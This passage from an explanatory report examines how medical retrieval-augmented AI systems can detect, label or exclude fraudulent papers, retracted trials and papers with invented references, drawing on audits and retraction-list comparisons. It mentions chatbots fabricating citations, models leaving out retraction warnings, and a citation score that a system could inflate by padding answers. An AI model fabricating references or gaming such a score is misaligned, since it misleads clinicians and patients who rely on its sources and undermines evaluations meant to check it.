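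All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. The study also did not include the specialised software that investigators use to compare images across papers. Builders of a RAG system have to check the images before they split papers into passages, because the passages normally contain only text.

### Checklists for clinical trials

Reports of clinical trials contain many numbers, so a careful reader can often check whether the results are possible. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 checks for people who write systematic reviews, which combine the results of all the trials on a question. The researchers started with 76 candidate checks, asked more than 100 people with relevant experience to rate them, and settled the final list in a series of meetings.

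Some checks need only arithmetic. If 20 patients each give their pain a whole-number score, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. Other checks need medical knowledge, such as judging whether a hospital could have recruited the reported number of patients in the time stated. Reviewers also look for retraction notices, late trial registration, duplicated text and images, and implausible dropout numbers.

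This kind of reading can produce specific evidence against a paper, which a similarity score cannot. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence reversed its recommendation on the Fetal Pillow, an inflatable device for difficult caesarean births, after a trial of the device was retracted. Wilkinson and colleagues think an earlier check might have kept the trial out of the recommendation, because the trial's paper appears to contain statistical anomalies, some in the abstract.

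The checklist's main drawback is the time it takes. In user testing, 40 people took a median of 45 minutes per trial, and Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that two people assess each trial independently. At that rate, assessing 10,000 trials twice would take 15,000 hours, or eight to nine years of full-time work for one person. Language models might speed this up, and a funded project is investigating whether they can help.

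Of the 40 testers, 37 thought their judgements were reasonable, but this does not show how often the judgements were correct. Wilkinson and colleagues warn against using retraction to measure accuracy, because a journal's decision to retract is partly arbitrary. They also stress that the checklist is not a test for fraud, since an honest error can make a trial just as untrustworthy. Cochrane, a leading producer of systematic reviews, reports in *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* that the developers submitted the checklist to it for formal endorsement.

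### Checking a claim against other papers

A language model could also compare a paper's claims with the rest of the literature, but this works only if the text it retrieves is sound. In *MEDFABRIC*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested models on this kind of comparison. They made 646 pairs of true and false answers to medical questions, usually by changing a single word or number. In one pair, "with head injuries" became "without head injuries". Models had to label one answer at a time as true or fabricated, and the researchers varied the passage given as evidence.

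| Model | Correct passage | No passage | Wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 60.2 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.1 | 57.4 | 35.0 |

The scores are F1 averaged over the two labels, and random guessing would get about 50. The 91% and 35% compared in the study's abstract come from different models. GPT-4o's score fell from 91 to 47.

Both models did worse with a wrong passage than with none. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the passage misled the models, and that may be right. But a model that gave every answer the same label would score 33, so the small model, Qwen3-4B, may simply have called nearly every answer fabricated because it found no support in the passage.

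The wrong passages were about other subjects, so the system could detect them by how few words they shared with the question. When it skipped answers where this overlap was low, it still judged about half of all the answers, and its score on those rose from 61 to 74. A fraudulent paper would easily pass this filter because it is on the right subject.

Amirshahi and colleagues gave models false health pages, and a model that checks a claim against a fraudulent paper is in much the same position. It might approve a false claim because the fraudulent paper supports it, or flag a sound paper because the fraudulent one contradicts it.

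A detector can still fail when the related articles it is given have not been retracted. When Chen and colleagues gave Pub-Guard-LLM such articles, its F1 score fell from 76.2 to 49.9, close to the score for flagging every paper.

### What a flag justifies

The evidence best supports using flags to choose papers for human review. In the example with 2% bad papers, the detector flags 6,700 of 100,000 papers, including 90% of the bad ones. If two people each spend 45 minutes on every flagged paper, the review takes about 10,000 hours in total, compared with 150,000 hours for all 100,000 papers.

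Combining detectors could shorten the list further. Each flag multiplies the odds that a paper is fraudulent by s/a, which is 18 for the detector in the example and about 2.3 for Markowitz's model based on word categories. A flag from the first detector raises a 2% probability of fraud to 27%, and flags from both raise it to 46%. This assumes that the detectors make independent mistakes, but two detectors that respond to the same style of English would often be wrong about the same papers.

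When a detector flags a paper, ranking it lower in the search results is a reasonable precaution until somebody has read it. A sound paper flagged by mistake can then still appear when few others address the question. For the same reason, a lower rank gives no protection when the only paper on a question is fraudulent.

Removing a paper requires confirmed evidence about that particular paper, such as impossible averages or an image from another experiment. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend excluding trials that raise serious concerns, and running the analysis with and without trials that raise only some concerns. They advise reviewers to report their reasons in both cases. A database curator could do the same so that authors can challenge mistakes.

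If 2% of papers were fraudulent, automatically deleting every paper flagged by the example detector would remove about 2.7 sound papers for each fraudulent one. With a detector like Pub-Guard-LLM, many of those sound papers would probably come from low-ranked journals, which may be the only ones that have published on a neglected disease.

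## How can a database be kept in step with retractions?

A curator can catch most retractions by checking every document against two free lists, the Retraction Watch database and PubMed's retraction labels. It is harder to find other copies of a retracted paper and to attach a warning to every passage and saved summary. In a worked example with fairly favourable assumptions, about one retracted paper in seven is still missed.

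A full routine has eight steps:

1. Give every document a stable identifier and store it with each passage.
2. Link the versions of a paper, such as the preprint, the accepted manuscript and the journal article.
3. Download new retractions and expressions of concern every working day.
4. Match them to the stored documents and record the new status.
5. Apply the status to every passage from the document.
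6. Delete or rebuild anything the system made from the paper earlier, such as a cached summary.
7. Check the retrieved papers again when answering a question.
8. Log which papers each answer used, so that a later retraction leads back to it.

Tay advises builders of academic search tools to load the Retraction Watch data, filter out retracted papers by default, and look up the identifier of any PDF a user uploads.

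### Identifiers

The usual identifier is the DOI, a permanent code that a publisher registers for each publication. Papers in PubMed also have a PubMed number. A builder should store both, because an entry in the retraction data may have only one. According to Crossref's documentation page for the data, *Retraction Watch*, the DOI field can be blank or contain the word "unavailable", and the PubMed field can be blank or 0. Software that treats these placeholders as real identifiers could match unrelated papers.

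Matches by DOI are very reliable. Mohasel Arjomandi compared the titles in his two sources for a random sample of 300 matches. The titles agreed for all 292 papers that had one in both sources.

Without an identifier, a builder has to compare titles, which is harder because databases capitalize and punctuate them differently and some add the word "retracted" at the start or end. Gracia's title matching was occasionally wrong, so a person should confirm a title match before the software deletes anything.

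Mohasel Arjomandi matched 52,254 of 62,735 retracted papers (83.3%) to his citation graph, the network of papers and the references between them. A current biomedical database should have a higher match rate, because his graph covered all fields and was close to complete only up to September 2023. A low match rate isn't always a problem, because a retracted paper that is missing from the retrieval database can do no harm there. A retracted paper is dangerous if it is in the database under an identifier that the retraction data lacks. The 83.3% figure doesn't separate these two cases.

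### Where the retraction data comes from

Publishers can report their retractions to Crossref, but many do not. Science Editor (2024) describes the data from publishers as "markedly incomplete" and warns readers not to assume a paper still stands just because no retraction is listed.

Retraction Watch's staff fill much of this gap by searching publishers' websites and scholarly databases and following up reports from readers. Crossref bought their database in September 2023, and since January 2025 it has supplied the entries through the service that software uses to look up publications. The same retraction can appear twice, once from the publisher and once from Retraction Watch, and according to Crossref, each entry has a "source" field that shows which of them it came from. Anyone can also download the whole Retraction Watch database as a file, which its staff update every working day.

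The file distinguishes retractions, corrections, expressions of concern and reinstatements. A retrieval database therefore needs to record which of these notices a paper has received. If a journal reinstates a paper, the software should remove the warning, which it can't do if it has already deleted the record. Crossref cautions that the file covers expressions of concern and corrections less fully than retractions.

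### How much the lists miss

The best test of retraction lists in medicine compares three of them on the same journals. Sebo and Sebo (2025), in *Comparing the performance of Retraction Watch Database, PubMed, and Web of Science*, searched for retracted papers from 131 high-impact journals in nine medical fields and found 878. Retraction Watch listed 92.8% of them, PubMed 86.3% and the citation index Web of Science 83.6%. The table shows how coverage varied across six of the fields.

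| Field | Retracted papers | In Retraction Watch | In PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesiology | 382 | 99% | 97% |
| General internal medicine | 125 | 93% | 80% |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 116 | 75% | 83% |
| Oncology | 92 | 92% | 85% |
| Radiology | 33 | 85% | 52% |
| Dermatology | 18 | 94% | 56% |

Anaesthesiology raises the overall figures because it accounted for 44% of the papers and had the best coverage. Retraction Watch listed 88% of the remaining papers and PubMed 78%. Even these shares are probably too high, since a retraction missing from all three lists would not be among the 878.

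Checking both Retraction Watch and PubMed is clearly better than checking either alone. The counts for each journal imply that together they listed at least 843 of the 878 papers (96%), or 93% if anaesthesiology is excluded. Much of the gain comes from one journal, *Obstetrics & Gynecology*, where PubMed listed 42 of 47 retracted items and Retraction Watch only 22.

Of the 63 items missing from Retraction Watch, 24 were guidelines from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists. The college may have withdrawn some because newer advice had replaced them. This is still a serious gap for a medical RAG system, because guidelines are direct instructions to doctors.

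PubMed and Retraction Watch each list retractions that the other lacks. In Mohasel Arjomandi's much larger comparison, PubMed flagged 88.8% of the Retraction Watch papers that had a PubMed number, missing about one in nine. Retraction Watch lacked 3,205 papers that PubMed flagged as retracted, three-quarters of which had notices from 2024 or later. Retraction Watch therefore seems weakest on recent retractions, which daily updates are meant to catch.

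### Merging the lists

A builder who merges several retraction lists has to deal with contradictions and with entries that aren't papers. Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources*, merged four lists and found that only 3% of the entries appeared in all four. The sources contradicted one another on 21% of the entries, with one source marking a publication as retracted and another having a record of it without the mark. For the other three-quarters, every source that had a record of the publication marked it as retracted, so much of the low overlap came from differences in coverage.

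Schneider and colleagues also checked 201 entries by hand. Only 115 were retracted publications, and 59 were retraction notices. A database builder who deleted every document whose DOI is on such a list would also delete many of the notices that explain why papers were retracted.

Differences in coverage do not explain all the disagreement between databases about which publications are retracted. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* compared 11 databases, counting only publications that each one covered, and still found low agreement across 85,392 items.

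Copied records mark retractions less reliably than the main lists do. Caitlin Bakker, a librarian at the University of Regina, and her colleagues looked for 441 retracted public health papers in 11 resources, including PubMed, Scopus and Web of Science. They found more than 2,800 records, and fewer than half of them identified the paper as retracted, she told Retraction Watch in *‘A threat to the integrity of scientific publishing’* (2024). Anyone building a database from bought or copied records should therefore check each paper's status separately.

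Retraction flags can also disappear. Salami (2025), in *Dataset tracking DOIs marked as retracted in Crossref as of April 2023*, lists 208 publications that Crossref marked as retracted in April 2023 but not in July 2024. A flag may disappear because someone corrected a mistake or lost the data, so the database's update routine should keep the warning until a person has checked the publisher's page.

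Some retractions may not be on any list. ACM, a large computing society, keeps a "dark archive", and Oppenlaender points out that material ACM has retracted or removed may not appear in any public database.

### What publishers should send

Much of this inconsistency starts with publishers, who label retractions in different ways. Some give the retraction notice the same DOI as the paper, and others delete the paper's record when they should update it. NISO, an American standards body for publishing and libraries, set out a voluntary common practice in *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024). Bakker co-chaired the group that wrote the document.

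Under CREC, the publisher should put "RETRACTED:" at the start of the paper's title, stamp the PDF, and publish a free notice, with links between the notice and the paper. The colon lets software distinguish a retracted paper from an article called, for example, "Retracted Teeth". The publisher should also send the change in machine-readable form to every aggregator that received the original. Aggregators should then update their records "in a timely manner", but CREC sets no deadline.

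Searching for titles that begin with "RETRACTED:" is an easy extra check. It doesn't find papers with expressions of concern, since publishers generally leave the title and PDF unchanged when they issue one. Finding those papers requires the retraction data or the link to the notice.

Several cases remain difficult even for a publisher that follows CREC:

- A journal may have closed without anyone taking responsibility for its papers. There may then be no way to issue a notice.
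- One notice can retract a whole batch of papers. If there are more than three, CREC recommends a title that gives only their number and the reason, so software has to follow the links to find out which papers they are. Paper-mill retractions often come in batches.
- A journal may retract a paper and republish a corrected version, as happened with the Mediterranean diet trial. CREC allows the corrected version to be a new version under the old DOI, in which case a lookup by DOI could flag both.
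- A publisher occasionally removes the text altogether, for example because of a court order or a risk to somebody's privacy. The builder should then delete the stored text, since a label would not be enough.

### Preprints and other copies

A retraction notice names the journal article, so the curator has to find the preprint and any other copies separately. Under CREC, publishers should include a link to the preprint in the data they supply, if they have one. They should also consider telling preprint servers and university repositories about the retraction, but NISO acknowledges that a publisher may not know where copies are.

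CREC's table of responsibilities gives the author the job of considering and contacting these hosts. That is reasonable for an honest mistake, but an author who invented the data has little reason to publicize the retraction. The preprint server or repository then decides what to do.

A builder therefore has to link the versions of a paper before any of them is retracted. Documents with the same authors and nearly the same title are probably versions of one paper. The retriever's vectors can also help, since most passages in a preprint will closely match passages in the published article. Similar vectors are not enough by themselves, however, because different papers written from the same paper-mill template may also closely resemble each other.

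The preprint's record should state that the journal version has been retracted and give the reason if there is one. Fabricated data discredits both versions, but the preprint may be fine if the journal retracted its article because it had published the wrong file.

### From the record to the answer

The safest design stores a paper's status once and looks it up by the paper's identifier whenever a passage from it comes up. Copying the status into every passage creates many more chances to fail. An average full text in peS2o yields about 18 passages. If the copying fails for 1% of passages, independently, the chance that at least one of the 18 keeps its old status is

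1 − 0.99^18 = 17%

With a single stored status that fails 1% of the time, the chance is 1%.

Saved summaries also need updating after a retraction. If a system has written an overview of gastric cancer from 12 papers and a journal retracts one of them, flagging that paper's passages doesn't change the overview. The system can find and rebuild the overview only if it recorded the overview's sources.

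The software can check for retractions when it answers a question. This takes little computation, because it has to look up only the ten or so papers it has retrieved. The check catches retractions issued since the last update and any that a failed update missed. If it removes a passage, the retriever should fetch the next-ranked one. The check relies on the same retraction lists as the updates, so it can't catch a retraction that is missing from them.

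How often the builder updates the data usually matters less than how well the matching works. Journals retracted about 130 a month of the 10.5 million papers that Mohasel Arjomandi followed, so a month-old copy of the retraction list would miss about 130 retractions and a day-old copy about four. But during the mass retractions between October 2023 and January 2024, a month-old copy would have missed roughly 800.

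Sometimes a user wants a retracted paper, perhaps to study the history of a claim. Tay suggests then giving the model the retraction notice along with the paper and having ordinary code add the word "retracted" to the citation. Code is better for this because a model may leave the warning out, as the audits of research tools showed.

The log of past answers should list every passage the model received, because an answer can draw on a passage without citing it. The system also has to keep the log for years, because retraction is so slow that a three-month log would miss most answers that used a retracted paper. Medical questions are private, which is a good reason to store the identifiers of the answer and its papers separately from the question.

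### Following 10,000 retracted papers

Suppose a database contains 10,000 retracted papers and its curator uses both Retraction Watch and PubMed. The table shows what happens to these papers at each step of the routine. The 4% rate comes from Sebo and Sebo's counts, and the other three rates are assumptions.

| What goes wrong | Assumed rate | Papers that slip through | Papers still on track |
|---|---|---|---|
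| Neither list has the retraction | 4% | 400 | 9,600 |
| The entry does not match the stored paper | 5% | 480 | 9,120 |
| An unlinked copy stays in the database | 5% | 456 | 8,664 |
| A passage or summary keeps its old status | 1% | 87 | 8,577 |

In total, 1,423 papers slip through, or 14%. No single step fails badly, but the losses add up.

With PubMed alone, which missed 13.7% of Sebo and Sebo's papers, the total rises to about 2,290. If only 83.3% of entries matched, as in Mohasel Arjomandi's citation graph, the total would be about 2,480. That is close to a worst case, for the reasons given above. Multiplying his 83.3% by his 88.8% would be wrong, because the first figure covers all retracted papers and the second covers only those with a PubMed number.

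Some of the loss is easy to recover. If a second search by title found four-fifths of the 480 unmatched papers, the total loss would fall from 1,423 to about 1,060.

Even the imperfect routine makes an answer much less likely to draw on an unflagged retracted paper. At biomedicine's overall retraction rate, the chance falls from 0.9% to 0.13% for an answer that uses ten random passages.

### What tools disclose about their checks

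Some tools already look up retractions for human readers. GetFTR, a service that helps researchers reach the full text of papers, has a browser extension that puts a "Retraction" button next to an affected paper in search results. It uses data from Crossref and Retraction Watch, according to an announcement on Library Learning Space. MSK Library found that another extension, LibKey Nomad, showed a warning in PubMed's search results. These warnings don't reach a model that receives only a paper's text.

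Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant exclude retracted papers, according to Tay. This is blunt, but it doesn't rely on a model to pass on a warning. Consensus and Elicit have named the retraction data they use, which is helpful, but Elicit's audit result shows that naming a source doesn't guarantee that the check works.

Users of ordinary research software can also be unsure where its retraction data comes from. In *Retracted articles*, a thread on the forum of the reference manager Zotero, a user asks whether retraction warnings rely on Retraction Watch alone or also on what publishers report to Crossref. The answer matters because some retracted papers are listed in only one of these sources.

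Chauhan proposes that AI systems for science come with a "training corpus card", a short public description of their literature. His example, for an imaginary chemistry system, lists the sources, the date of the newest literature and whether the system's own reports can enter its database. Its entry for retraction filtering is "Yes; Crossref and Retraction Watch". He also wants readers to be able to tell whether the builders removed retracted papers or only flagged them.

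The card would be more useful if it gave the date of the last retraction update, since a filter that ran only once, in 2023, would still count as a "yes". MSK Library similarly asks that AI tools date their sources and give users an easy way to report errors.

### Scoring the result

A curator could test the routine with Chauhan's retraction-aware score, which falls as unflagged retracted papers make up more of an answer's supporting citations. Running the same questions before and after an update would show whether the new data affected the answers.

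However, a system can raise its score without removing or flagging a retracted paper. An answer with four supporting citations, one of them retracted and unflagged, scores 0.75. Adding 16 sound citations raises the score to 0.95, even though the retracted paper may still support the main claim. Chauhan excludes irrelevant references from the calculation to discourage padding, but a system can still pad an answer with relevant ones.

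An average score can also hide errors concentrated in one topic. If 1,000 answers have ten supporting citations each, an average of 0.998 means that 20 citations went to retracted papers without a warning, and all 20 could concern the same treatment. It is better to report the number of such citations alongside the score and to list the questions that produced them.

Chauhan suggests calculating the score from Retraction Watch and Crossref data. If a curator has already filtered the database with the same data, any retracted paper missing from the data will also count as sound in the score. In the example of 10,000 papers, the 400 that neither list contains would not lower the score. To find them, somebody would have to sample cited papers and check the publishers' own pages.

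## Is it enough to remove retracted papers?

Removing retracted papers from a retrieval database is not enough, because other papers repeat their results. A growing number of papers also cite studies that never existed and so can't be on any retraction list. Most papers with either problem have no warning label, and many are sound apart from a sentence or two, so a curator can't simply delete them.

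### Retracted trials in meta-analyses

The best evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials into one estimate. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) identified 1,330 randomised trials that journals had retracted by November 2024. They searched Google Scholar and Scopus and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from these trials. The reviews contained 4,095 eligible meta-analyses. The researchers recalculated each one from its published data, kept the 3,902 whose results they could reproduce almost exactly, and recalculated those without the retracted trials.

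| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The direction of the effect reversed | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Either of these | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

The percentages differ slightly from the raw counts because they account for meta-analyses that share a review or a trial. About four in five meta-analyses kept the direction and significance of their results. Avenell, Bolland and colleagues report that an earlier study of 50 meta-analyses, by Fanelli and colleagues, found little influence from retractions. The two results conflict less than they seem to.

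The 218 meta-analyses that changed in both ways appear to include those in which journals had retracted every trial. There were 205 of these among the original 4,095, and they probably make up most of the 218. When every trial has been retracted, the review's conclusion has lost its support, but there is no evidence for the opposite conclusion either.

Taking any trial out of a small meta-analysis can change the result, so a change after removing retracted trials doesn't prove that their data were false. Xu and colleagues did not remove sound trials for comparison. Trials retracted for reasons other than their data could serve as a rough comparison, but the published figures for that group match those for another subgroup, including the confidence limits, which looks like a copying error. The direction of the result reversed in 8.5% of the meta-analyses affected by data problems and in 8.4%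 overall, so the rate for trials retracted for other reasons can't have been very different.

In 38% of the reviews, a journal had already retracted at least one of the trials before the review was published, so the reviewers could have avoided including it. For the other 62%, checking a retraction list before publication would not have helped. In a smaller study of 50 reviews in leading medical journals, 74% of the reviews were published before the retraction, according to the French research centre CRESS.

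### A pooled estimate with and without a fabricated trial

An invented example shows how a single trial can do this. Four trials measure how much a drug reduces pain on a ten-point scale, and somebody made up trial D. A simple meta-analysis gives precise trials more weight:

pooled effect = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

Here yᵢ is the result of trial i and SEᵢ is its standard error, a measure of uncertainty.

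| Trial | Reduction in pain (points) | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.50 | 4 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.50 | 4 |
| C | −0.9 | 1.00 | 1 |
| D (fabricated) | 1.5 | 0.33 | 9 |

With all four trials, the pooled effect is 12.6/18, or 0.70 points (95% interval 0.24 to 1.16), a statistically significant benefit. Without trial D, it is −0.9/9, or −0.10 points (−0.75 to 0.55), so there is no sign that the drug works. Trial D has half of the weight because whoever made it up reported a small standard error, which an honest team would have to recruit many patients to get.

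Many reviews use a random-effects model, which weights trials more equally when their results disagree. Here it would give an estimate of 0.30 points, with an interval from −0.81 to 1.42. Trial D would still reverse the direction of the estimate but would no longer produce a significant benefit.

Adding sound evidence also reduces the fabricated trial's effect. If the sound trials had nine times as much weight and the same average, trial D would bring the simple estimate only to 0.06. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in real reviews, where the odds of a reversal were 2.6 times as high with ten studies as with 20 or more.

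If a journal retracts trial D, a curator can delete the paper from the database, but the review's abstract will still contain the estimated reduction of 0.7 points. An abstract rarely lists every trial behind its estimate, so neither the retriever nor the model can detect that the number depends on the deleted paper.

### From reviews to guidelines

The 218 meta-analyses came from 68 reviews, and Xu and colleagues found 157 guideline documents that used evidence from those reviews. Far fewer of these guidelines may have given wrong advice, because a guideline can use only the parts of a review that did not change.

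For example, one review compared droperidol and granisetron, two drugs for nausea after surgery. With all 19 trials, the risk ratio was 1.36 (95% interval 1.05 to 1.77), a significant difference. With only the three trials that journals had not retracted, it was 0.94 (0.67 to 1.33), no clear difference. A 2014 guideline cited the review but didn't use this result. But it called the safety of such drugs well established, based partly on meta-analyses, even though journals had retracted all eight trials in the review's analysis of dizziness.

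Removing a retracted trial from a medical RAG system's database leaves in place the guidelines and reviews that relied on it, which are usually the system's best sources. They may cite the trial directly or cite a review that included it, so checking whether a guideline has itself been retracted does not detect the problem.

### Citations after retraction

Ordinary papers can also pass on a retracted result. Gracia randomly sampled 400 papers that had been retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 of them in OpenAlex. Of these, 212 (53%) were cited by another work at least a year after their retraction. The one-year gap matters because an author who had already submitted a manuscript may not have known about the retraction. The median paper had one such citation, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210.

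The share is higher in microRNA research, a field that paper mills favour. About 70% of 887 retracted papers on the subject were still cited after retraction, according to *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*.

Retraction seems to reduce citations. The retracted papers in Mohasel Arjomandi's data had more citations than comparison papers before retraction, but only 0.47 times as many two years after it. They still received about two citations per paper in that second year. The Scientist describes a study of problematic papers that found little evidence that retractions or expressions of concern had any effect. The researchers were not surprised, because the notices had come years after publication, when the papers were probably already embedded in the literature.

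Articles that cite retracted papers rarely mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in open-access articles that cited a retracted biomedical paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. The articles date from 2019 or earlier, and practice may have improved since. Notorious papers are an exception. Hsiao and Schneider cite a study of Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, which found that 72% of citations from 2011 to 2018 acknowledged the retraction.

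Wikipedia has editors who look for such problems, but they take a long time to fix them. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* covers 1,181 citations of retracted papers. In 72% of cases, an editor had added the citation before the retraction, or afterwards without a proper warning. These citations stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.7 years.

### References to papers that do not exist

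Authors who ask a chatbot for references may receive invented ones, and some of these are now being published. Chatbots seem to invent references mainly when users ask for citations. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), ten commercial models gave no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for any.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues measured the result in an audit that *The Lancet* published in May 2026. They checked about 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, dated from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The rise was steep, as figures in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) show:

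| Period | Papers with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 1 in 277 |

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the review identified fake references. Software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the title on record with the title cited. If the titles differed, the software applied several filters to remove false alarms, then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It counted a title as invented if none of them contained it. If the paper existed under another identifier, it recorded an ordinary reference error.

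The check had a precision of 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged are probably real. The validation did not estimate how many invented references the check missed, according to Practical Neurology. It probably missed many. The software skipped the 23% of references that had no PubMed number, according to HealthDay (2026). An invented paper has no PubMed number, so the audit could catch it only if the reference carried another paper's number.

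Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method and found a far higher rate of invented references than Topaz. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from papers in PubMed Central and three preprint collections, and measured how much the share without a match exceeded its level before ChatGPT. In PubMed Central, the excess was 0.27% of references in August 2025. At about 51 references per paper, that is one invented reference for every seven papers. Topaz's figures for the end of 2025 imply one for every 195 papers.

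The references that Topaz's team skipped could explain much of this gap. Zhao and colleagues' figure could also be too high if something else made titles harder to match after 2022. Topaz's count is best read as a minimum.

Topaz's team found 16.7 invented references per 10,000 review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that one reason for the difference is that reviews have longer reference lists. Because the rates are per paper, an individual reference in a review may be no more likely to be invented than one elsewhere. Topaz also said that his team had not followed patients and could not measure any harm to them.

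Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with invented references by the time of the audit. Many of those papers were only months old, and the publishers may not have known about the problem. Peer review evidently does not catch it reliably either. When Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

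### An invented reference in a retrieved passage

One paper in Topaz's audit, published in a cancer journal, was about ways of joining the ureters to a piece of bowel. Of its 30 checked references, 18 did not exist. These 18 fitted the narrow topic, listed real urologists as authors and had plausible dates.

Suppose such a paper claims that one technique causes fewer blockages than another and cites an invented trial as reference 14. When a builder splits the paper into passages, the claim and its "14" go into one passage, and the reference list goes into another or disappears. Gracia checked 3,001 papers in peS2o, the collection that OpenScholar searched in its evaluation, and found a reference section in only 3 of them.

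A surgeon then asks which technique is better. The passage matches the question closely, so the retriever returns it, and the model repeats the claim and cites the paper. The paper exists and contains the claim, so a reader who checks the citation will find it correct. The reader would discover the problem only by looking up the paper's reference 14.

The invented trial may also turn up in search results. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and appear only as references in other papers. A research tool that searches by title could return one of these entries as a real study. Their check accepted a reference as real when several papers cited the same title, so it would have missed an invented reference that enough authors had copied.

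An invented reference does not make a claim false or a paper fraudulent. According to *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), *PNAS* retracted a commentary in July 2026 after finding that most of its dozen or so references did not exist. The authors had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed numbers to format as references and had not checked the output. They may well have had real papers in mind that supported what they wrote.

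Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, want journals to retract any paper with an invented reference. Topaz told Retraction Watch that retraction is right when the invented references are central to the conclusions, but that a correction may be enough when one or two are incidental. In his data, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references. His distinction suits a RAG system better, since it retrieves single claims and has to identify those that have lost their support.

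### Tracing what depends on a false paper

A curator could follow citation links from a false paper to the papers that rely on it:

1. Find the citing papers in an outside index such as OpenAlex, since the database may have no reference lists.
2. Read the sentences in which they cite the false paper.
3. Set aside papers that only mention or criticise it.
4. Ask whether the conclusion of each remaining paper would stand without it.
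5. Repeat the process for papers that cite any conclusion that fails.

The fourth step is the hardest, because authors cite papers for many reasons. A meta-analysis that includes a fabricated trial uses its numbers, and somebody can recalculate the result without them. A laboratory team may have chosen to study a gene because a fabricated paper linked it to cancer, but their own experiment could still be sound. The Cureus paper on dark circles cited the fake bixonimania trial to discuss its findings, but its measurements of patients did not come from that trial.

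*A protocol to gather, characterize and analyze incoming citations of retracted articles* (2021) describes a method in which a reader records whether each citing text mentions the retraction, whether it treats the findings as valid, and why it cites the article, such as to give information or to correct the cited work. These records help distinguish criticism of a retracted article from use of its findings, but judging whether a citing paper's conclusion would hold without the retracted article takes knowledge of the subject.

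Most papers that cite unreliable work would probably keep their findings without it. *Does identification of misconduct in studies affect medical guidelines?* quotes a study by Avenell and colleagues, who examined a group of trial reports affected by misconduct. By 2016, 1,158 publications had cited these reports, including 68 reviews, guidelines and clinical trials. The researchers judged that the findings of 13 of the 68 would probably change if the reports were excluded, and they were unsure about another eight. Deleting all 68 would have removed 47 documents whose findings would probably stand. By 2018, only one of the 68 appeared to have had its findings reassessed.

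The same mistake would do far more harm across a whole database. In Mohasel Arjomandi's data, 218,561 biomedical papers from 2015 to 2023 cite at least one retracted paper. Such a citation is weak evidence of fraud, and someone would have to read the citing paper to find out whether it depends on the retracted work.

Tracing can also miss papers that depend on a false result if it follows only direct citations. Hsiao and Schneider recount a case study in which 35 papers described the methods or results of one retracted paper, and 161 others cited those 35. Twenty-three of the 161 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it.

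Language models could do much of the reading if they can access the text. Gracia had Claude read 32 citations of retracted papers to see how the citing papers had used them. A second reading confirmed only 24, short of the minimum of 28 he had set, mainly because publishers' websites blocked access. None of those 24 citations mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted results. Gracia reports them as individual cases, so 15 in 24 is not an estimate of how often citing papers depend on retracted work.

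## Should doubtful sources be excluded, labelled or given less weight?

The right policy for a doubtful source depends on how much the curator knows about it. Exclusion suits papers with confirmed fabrication, and labels suit retracted or disputed papers that users may still ask about. Giving less weight suits papers under suspicion, but it protects an answer only if enough reliable passages address the same question. Any of these policies can also harm honest authors or make ordinary answers worse.

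### Admitting only trusted sources

The strictest form of exclusion is to admit only a few kinds of document. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a system that searches only the guidelines of Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a slightly broader rule, which allows guidelines, regulators' safety documents, peer-reviewed consensus statements, textbooks and validated hospital procedures, but no unvetted web pages. Either rule would keep out the typical paper-mill article, which is a laboratory study of one gene in one tumour.

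The main drawback of excluding doubtful sources is reduced coverage. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports that answers from a curated collection addressed the question in 48.5% of evaluations, against 91.5% for open web search. When the collection had nothing suitable, the model usually reported this instead of inventing an answer. When answers did address the question, those from the curated collection met slightly more of the six other criteria (5.3 on average, against 4.9), but the questions it covered may have been easier. With unanswered questions included, web search met more of these criteria (4.75 on average, against 4.19).

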